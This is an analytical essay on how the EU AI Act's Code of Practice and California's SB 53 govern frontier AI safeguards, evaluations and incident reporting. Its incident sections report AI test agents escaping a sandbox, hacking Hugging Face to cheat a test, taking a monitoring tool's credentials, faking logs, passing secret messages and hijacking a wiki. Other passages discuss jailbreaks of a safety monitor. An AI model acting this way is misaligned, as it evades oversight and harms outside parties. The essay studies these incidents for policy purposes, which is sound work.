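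If a model has several versions with different safeguards, such as Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe how they differ in safeguards and risk. GovAI found that biological evaluations have concentrated on ordinary public release and covered programs for trusted users less consistently. This is a serious gap, because when a company gives vetted customers a less restricted model, much of the case for safety depends on the vetting. Appendix 3.3 would then require thorough testing of the vetting itself.

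### Outside evaluators before and after release

Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. Both must follow the same standards, including those for testing safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interprets the Code as calling for outside evaluation of each new frontier model, repeated at least every six months for a developer's most capable models.

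An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and the developer may not store or analyze the evaluator's tests without permission. This is stricter than what OpenAI offered the outside testers of GPT-5 in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI would agree not to retain their data if they asked and if it was technically feasible. Testers who had worked with the unreleased model also needed the company's approval to publish, although METR did publish its full report. The Code requires developers to attach any available outside reports to the Model Report and to let evaluators control publication. These duties apply only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a nondisclosure agreement could still keep findings out of the Model Report.

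A developer may go without outside evaluators if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. A developer that finds nobody must treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is sensible because it makes the risk harder to justify without outside evaluation. But the developer also influences how many evaluators apply, since few will if it offers poor access. The AI Office has held a workshop on which evaluators should count as qualified and independent, and reported on it in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

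Even when evaluators take part, they typically get limited access to the model, limited technical information and limited time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The paper also observes that the Code doesn't make clear what "appropriate" access means in practice, and proposes a scale of access levels to clarify this. Better access would make evaluators less likely to miss or overestimate dangerous abilities, but it would also take up company staff's time.

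Measure 3.5 requires the developer, after release, to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards. With only the public version, they can test whether the filters fail, but they may not be able to tell whether the model can't do something or merely refuses. The less restricted version lets them measure what an attacker would gain by bypassing the safeguards.

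The developer may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when the findings would materially increase the risk. But the developer chooses the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, and "adequate number" could mean very few.

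Developers must also monitor how people use their models. At a July 2026 meeting of signatories, the AI Office presented ways to supplement pre-release tests with data on real use, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data is especially valuable for showing that safeguards work, because attackers keep trying new methods after testing ends.

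### The "similarly safe or safer" route

The exception for similar models removes much of this outside scrutiny, but it has a reasonable purpose. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) and releases them together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the smaller two, it can concentrate its effort on Opus.

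The developer goes through the following steps for each risk:

1. It chooses a reference model. This must either have been on the market before the Code's publication on July 10, 2025, or have completed the Code's full assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report delivered to the AI Office.
2. It confirms that it knows enough about the reference model. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs the weights and everything else it would need to do a full assessment itself.
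3. It checks that there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.
4. It compares the two models. The new one must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, and it must not score higher on "light-weight benchmarks", which are quick standard tests. The Code disregards negligible differences, and minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference, for example in tools or safeguards, that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater.
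5. It justifies the comparison in the Model Report, having allowed a wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

If the new model passes, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. The developer also doesn't need to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, it doesn't need a six-monthly update either.

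The date in the first step is a weakness because it lets a company compare a new model with an old one whose risks it has never had to justify to the regulator. Claude Opus 4 went on sale in May 2025, so it is old enough to serve as a reference model, although Anthropic could not rule out that it needed stronger safeguards. The European Commission has given models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply with the AI Act. The developer of a new model normally has to establish that its risk is acceptable, but for an old reference model it is enough that nobody has reasonable grounds to think otherwise. This concession will matter less as models improve, because few new flagship models will score as low as one from early 2025.

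The light benchmarks are a more lasting problem. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. Here are some invented scores for a reference model and its successor:

| Test | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 virology questions, 3 with wrong answers in the key | 97 | 97 |
| 100 general science questions, 4 with wrong answers in the key | 96 | 96 |
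| Long laboratory-planning tasks that specialists judge a success | 15% | 60% |

Both models answer every sound question correctly, so neither question set could show even a large improvement. The new model is four times as likely to succeed at the long tasks, but those tasks aren't light benchmarks. A developer that looked only at the first two rows would conclude the models were equally capable.

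Models can beat human experts on a test without saturating it. The best models still miss many questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it could measure differences in knowledge between models.

Several conditions limit the abuse of saturated tests. The benchmarks must be relevant and at least "state-of-the-art", which is hard to claim for a test on which models already score near the maximum. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter also specifies that they must measure both general abilities and abilities related to the particular risk. The new model must not outscore the reference model on any of these benchmarks, apart from small differences that the Code disregards, so one good benchmark can be enough to block the exemption.

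The long tasks in the table would also block the exemption, because their results are a known difference in ability. A developer might avoid knowing about the difference by not running the tasks, but it would still have to carry out its own state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing, and an honest developer would probably discover the improvement that way. The exemption does remove evaluation by outsiders, so they would have less chance to catch a developer that had tested carelessly.

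A developer might also try to chain comparisons, using each model as the reference for a slightly stronger one. The Code seems to prevent this, although it doesn't address the tactic directly. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes models that use the exemption as having skipped or reduced parts of it. On that reading, each new model must be compared with one that has a complete assessment or one from before the Code.

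If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because users find a serious new bypass, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. That is a long time for a model already in public use. The developer would still have to restrict the model sooner if it found the risk was no longer acceptable.

### What developers have published

Published summaries of Model Reports are hard to find. This doesn't show that developers have broken the Code, because Measure 10.2 requires a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers may also remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Reports from the Code's first year may be incomplete because, until August 2, 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

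*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI outlined how its safety work aligns with the Code at the end of July 2026. Such an outline is much weaker evidence than the justification the AI Office should receive. System cards are more informative. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, includes an expert baseline, results from a version without the usual safeguards, and an explanation of why some tests were inconclusive. Measure 7.3 requires these in a Model Report, but a system card doesn't have to follow the Code's format or compare the overall risk with and without safeguards.

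The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+ and the other two a B-. xAI, which METR also lists as a signatory, got a D- for risk assessment and a D for information sharing. The institute graded the companies on its own criteria, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company failed to meet the Code, and xAI may have given the AI Office far more than it has published. Signatories must give the AI Office their full Model Reports, redacted only where national security laws require it, so the Office can judge much better than the public whether their evidence is adequate.

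## What the European AI Office can check and when it can stop a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, working through the AI Office, has had the power to demand information from developers, test their models, require changes, impose fines and take models off the EU market. It can use these powers when it finds a Model Report unconvincing. But developers don't need its approval to release a model, so the Commission can prevent harm only if it learns of a problem in time.

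### The four powers and their conditions

The mildest power is to request information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask for the documents that the AI Act requires a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. In each request, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose, list what the developer has to supply, set a deadline and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Office could use this power to obtain the full logs of an attack on a model's filters when the Model Report only summarizes them.

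Under the 2024 text of Article 92, the Commission can test a model itself if the information from developers is insufficient to assess compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the systems that host it, and ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't see what the testers tried.

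This is much more access than outside evaluators usually get. The Commission could use it to measure what a model can do with and without its safeguards, instead of relying on a developer's statement that the risk fell from "high" to "moderate". It can appoint independent experts to do the work, after considering matters such as their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

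The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission require measures from a developer where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. If an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, for instance with stronger filters. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

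The article requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand stronger filters but, oddly, not before it can have a model withdrawn. But EU law generally requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it would probably want evidence at least as strong for a withdrawal. If the developer offers to strengthen its safeguards during a "structured dialogue" with the Office, the Commission can instead make that promise binding and close the case.

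The Commission "requests" these measures under Article 93, but it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million, and one with a turnover below €500 million up to €15 million. The Commission can also fine developers for breaking the Act's rules on these models, giving bad answers to an information request or refusing access to a model.

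In each case, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A company whose safeguards failed even though it had tested them carefully would have a good defense, and a stronger one than a company that released a model after patching one bypass without checking how easily testers could find another. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the normal time limit for imposing a fine as five years after the conduct.

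### How this differs from a license

A signatory must normally submit its Model Report by the time it releases the model. It may submit the full report up to 15 business days later if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly provides an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. The Office might therefore not see the complete evidence until three weeks after the public started using the model.

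If the Office then spent the Code's usual 20 business days testing the safeguards, it would have its results seven weeks after release, and only then could it begin discussing stronger safeguards with the developer. OpenAI released the successor to GPT-6 Astra less than eleven weeks after Astra, so a regulator working at this pace would finish with one model shortly before the next arrived.

Under a licensing system, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so the developer has to wait if the regulator is slow, unsure or short of staff. Under the AI Act, the model stays in use during such a delay, and the public is exposed to whatever risk it carries. The drawback of licensing is that an overworked regulator could hold back harmless and useful models for months.

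Uncertainty also has different consequences under the two systems. Under the Code, signatories must treat doubt as a reason against release when making their own decisions, but once the model is on sale, the Commission needs grounds to intervene. The Office might test the hypothetical model whose safeguards outside testers bypassed in 40 hours, and after a month still not know how long the next bypass would take to find. A licensing authority could refuse approval because of that uncertainty, but the Commission might struggle to call the same result a "substantiated" concern. It would probably do better to argue that the developer had breached Article 55 by never assessing the risk properly.

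The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Under the July 2026 regulation, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and there must be prima facie evidence of an infringement. The Commission could in principle use this power to block a release, but it would have to know the release was coming and identify a rule the developer had apparently already broken, which is difficult when most of the duties begin with the release.

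Withdrawal works best for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off European users quickly. If the developer has published the weights, withdrawal can stop new downloads from the developer but can't retrieve the copies people already have. For such a model, a check after release may come too late, however strong the regulator's powers are.

### Developers that have not signed the Code

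Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025, so it made the same commitments on systemic risk as the other signatories but has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

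The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that developers who do not sign the Code of Practice compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The guidelines also warn that these developers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

Non-signatories still have an advantage in timing. A signatory must send the Office its justification for each release unprompted, while a non-signatory must keep technical documentation, including its test results, and hand it over when the Office asks. The Office might therefore not see a non-signatory's reasons for relying on its safeguards until it decides to look. However, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives developers some reason to sign.

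### The first requests and the people behind them

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

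Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that most of the requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. This was a reasonable place for a new regulator to start, because it knew least about those companies. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how closely the Office was examining the most capable models.

The Office has also opened channels for tips, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can complain about the AI systems the Office supervises, and companies that build products on a model can report its developer. People who work with developers can use a confidential Whistleblower Tool. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable for checking safeguard claims. An employee might know that the company stopped looking for bypasses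 after a week or left an embarrassing test out of its report, and the Office would have trouble discovering either from the documents alone.

The Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people. If testing one model took, say, three specialists for each of the Code's four specified risks, the unit could test three models at a time, with nobody left to read Model Reports.

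Outside experts can add to this capacity. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and the Commission can appoint them without an open call to evaluate models. According to Cornelißen, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also had access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September 10 and was testing both. OpenAI had released Astra a week earlier, before ENISA had finished testing it.

### Whether the Office learns of failures in time

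In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. They hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private collections of code, much of it within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including the credentials for a tool that was monitoring them.

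OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some of these warnings "could have triggered an earlier response".

Accounts differ on how the EU found out. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the breach from a company blog post. But according to Foo (2026), Commission officials told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI, and Anthropic in a separate case, had informed them before the incidents became public. The officials are better placed to know, but a private notice shortly before a public announcement would still have come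 too late to prevent the breach. A report in late May would have given the Office more than a month to ask how OpenAI was containing its tests.

The reporting rules probably didn't require a report. Article 55 covers "serious incidents", which the Act defines as those that cause death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model reaching the internet without permission doesn't meet that definition if it does no damage there. The July theft is a harder case because it is unclear whether copying credentials and code counts as serious harm to property. The Code is more specific and gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

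Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applied at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model it had never released. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concluded that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell, who thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. An unnamed Commission official partly disagreed, saying that the Commission won't police testing but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

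Scannell's reading fits the wording of the exemption better. The exemption doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to attack another company. The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. Stan reported that OpenAI's flagship, Sol, was one of the two models that took part. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time, the Commission could also argue, more simply, that OpenAI's duties for that model covered the incident.

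Whether the exemption covers escapes matters a great deal for models whose dangerous capabilities nobody can exclude, because developers often test these models before release with the safeguards removed. If escapes are exempt, the Office has no clear right to hear about an accident during the tests in which the model is most dangerous.

Article 55 requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay", but outsiders can't judge the delay unless they know when a report arrived. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. On September 7, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that Commission spokesperson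 Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived.

Four days later, Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. On October 9, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, and its experts worried that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

On October 14, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these hacks. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The questions cover security, outside evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The companies now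 have more reason to answer fully, because the Commission can fine them for incomplete answers to a formal request. These requests appear to be the furthest the Commission had gone by early December 2026. There were no public reports of a formal evaluation under Article 92, an order to change or withdraw a model, or a fine.

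## California's SB 53: publishing a safety framework and keeping to it

California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each developer decides what to promise in it. Unlike a signatory of the EU Code, the developer doesn't have to justify a model's risk as acceptable, and the law gives nobody the power to stop a release. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

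### The companies and risks the law covers

The law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any later training by the developer, such as fine-tuning. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

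Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They don't need a safety framework, and the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. The legislature used revenue to separate the two groups because it wanted to spare small companies whose models trail the most advanced ones. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded start-up could spend billions of dollars training a leading model before it had many customers.

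A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
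- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers fewer cyberattacks than the EU Code does. If a criminal gang closely supervised a model while it shut down a power grid, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition because people were directing it. The law defines a framework as a company's protocols for catastrophic risk, so its promises about human-directed hacking might not be binding.

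For biology, the important exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer might argue that its model only repeats what is in textbooks, but a model that works out why a user's experiment failed does more than that.

### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including how it:

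- sets capability thresholds and tests models against them;
- applies safeguards based on the results;
- reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include a summary of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

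Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state can then learn about models the public has never used, which is useful because developers often run their strongest models internally first. How much it learns depends on which assessments the developer's framework calls for.

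Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most types of incident count only if they cause actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior.

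The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. Their company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. Reports from insiders matter a lot under SB 53 because no state agency routinely tests the models or checks the published summaries against the underlying evidence.

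### When tests cannot exclude a dangerous capability

SB 53 has no rule for a model like Claude Opus 4, whose dangerous capabilities Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out. In its safety framework, the developer has to describe its thresholds and how it judges its safeguards, but it can set the thresholds wherever it likes. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and the final law doesn't either.

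SB 53 lets each developer decide whether a model needs safeguards when tests for dangerous abilities are inconclusive, and then holds the developer to that decision. For example, one company might promise in its framework to apply strong biological safeguards to every model unless tests have ruled out dangerous abilities. A competitor might promise the same safeguards only after tests have confirmed such abilities. Both frameworks are lawful. If both companies got inconclusive results and released their models without the safeguards, only the first company would have broken the law, even though its framework was more cautious.

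The law requires just as little when it comes to how well the safeguards work. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated it High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because the company could not rule out that it met that threshold. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and found six universal jailbreaks, which worked on every test prompt.

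OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over these jailbreaks. It pointed out that the monitor was only one of several safeguards and that bypassing it took a lot of effort, and it planned to fix the flaws. That may have been reasonable, and OpenAI was candid about the results. But SB 53 would have allowed the same release even if the testers had found 60 universal jailbreaks, as long as OpenAI's framework permitted it and the company didn't mislead anyone.

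### What makes the promises binding

Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than damage to its reputation. Now the attorney general, and nobody else, can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, against a large developer that fails to follow its framework, publish a required document or report an incident.

The maximum penalty is low for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would owe at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.01% of its revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would come to $300 million. But the law doesn't explain how to count violations. A court that treated each day or each model as a separate violation could reach a much larger total.

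The attorney general can seek the same penalties if a large developer makes a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it complies with its framework. This ban applies most directly to claims about safeguards. A company could face a penalty if it announced that its filters reliably block questions about weapons while its own testers kept getting answers. But the attorney general would have to prove that the claim was misleading, whereas a signatory of the EU Code has to justify its claim to the regulator. A company that barely tests its filters and says little about them may not have misled anyone.

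The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold, so a sincere belief with no evidence behind it isn't enough. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework and then breaks it can still owe a penalty.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The distinction between misleading statements and broken commitments matters in the first prominent accusation under the law. Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that the release violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to keep any model rated High in cybersecurity from deceiving the company or sabotaging its safety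 research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the system card and explained that it meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cybersecurity ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

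This is an inability argument, and OpenAI's evidence for it was weak. The company acknowledged that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability, because one of its earlier, less advanced models already led the rankings for completing long tasks without help.

OpenAI had therefore resolved two doubts about the same model in opposite ways. It applied the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out High cybersecurity ability. It couldn't measure autonomy reliably either, but it didn't treat the model as autonomous. SB 53 doesn't prevent this because it has no rule about how developers should treat uncertainty.

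OpenAI would have had a weak defense if the Midas Project's reading was correct. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The dispute is therefore mostly about what OpenAI's framework means. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the relevant documents were unambiguous. If a court agreed with him, OpenAI's good faith might excuse its statements about compliance, but not the missing safeguards.

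The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have sought a penalty over the release.

The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked where the safeguards for autonomous models were now. Several experts also thought that the models had met OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …*

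Johnston agreed with them but thought the point could be disputed, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about whether its models had met the threshold. The article called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. That is out of date if this is the framework OpenAI publishes under SB 53, because the law requires OpenAI to keep the commitments in it, even though OpenAI was free to choose them.

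### Whether the law rewards vague or weak promises

A developer can also avoid breaking a commitment by removing it from its framework. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need permission, the new version can be weaker, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause work on a model that was too dangerous for its safeguards even if competitors carried on. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

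If Anthropic's commitments were part of its framework under SB 53, the company could have faced a penalty for ignoring them in January 2026, but not for ignoring them after it removed them. If they were only in a separate company policy, SB 53 never required Anthropic to follow them, although the company still could not mislead the public about them. California could not have used SB 53 to make Anthropic keep or restore the commitments in either case.

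There are good reasons to let companies revise their frameworks. Tests go out of date, and a company that had to keep every threshold from 2025 might spend its effort on the wrong risks. Companies would also make fewer promises if they could never withdraw them. The law does prevent secret changes. Critics, customers and employees can see the new version and the company's reasons for it, though perhaps not in time to influence a release. The wording seems to let a company loosen its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change up to four weeks later.

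The law penalizes a company for breaking its commitments but not for making weak ones, which gives companies a reason to promise little and word it loosely. The legislature removed some protection against this during drafting. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", and another would have made them hire independent auditors every year from 2030. The final version only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds and safeguards, and doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether it complied. Johnston described what remains as a duty to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

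A vague framework does carry some risks for the developer. The attorney general could argue that a framework with no real thresholds isn't the document the law requires. Developers that have signed the EU Code must define measurable tiers for the AI Office anyway, and would have trouble explaining why their California framework was much looser. These pressures probably prevent an empty framework, but they do less to prevent a detailed one with a few convenient ambiguities, which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of exploiting.

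### The Hugging Face attack and the attorney general's lawsuit

In the state's view, the incident-reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The attack had not killed or injured anybody, and KQED explained that the law also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

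That exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests. It covers only deception in tests designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. After Snow's testimony, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring, so OpenAI may have had to report it if the deception also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state doesn't seem to have adopted this reading. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

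Later that month, OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company proposed that developers monitor such models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the attack. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the extra costs could protect established companies from newer competitors. That objection would be much weaker if the new duties applied only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold.

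Attorney General Rob Bonta had told Reuters in February that he was setting up a program to hold AI companies accountable (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). After the attack, his office opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September it served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

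California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

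SB 53 most clearly punishes developers for misleading the public and breaking their own safety policies. Yet the title page of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. This is probably because he wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its risky practices, while SB 53 only lets him seek financial penalties when a developer breaks its framework. A breach of SB 53 could still support his case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices. California's older laws may give the state more power over AI developers than SB 53, which it wrote to regulate them.

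The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. A court may eventually force OpenAI to hand over more, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to demand access to a model and test it.

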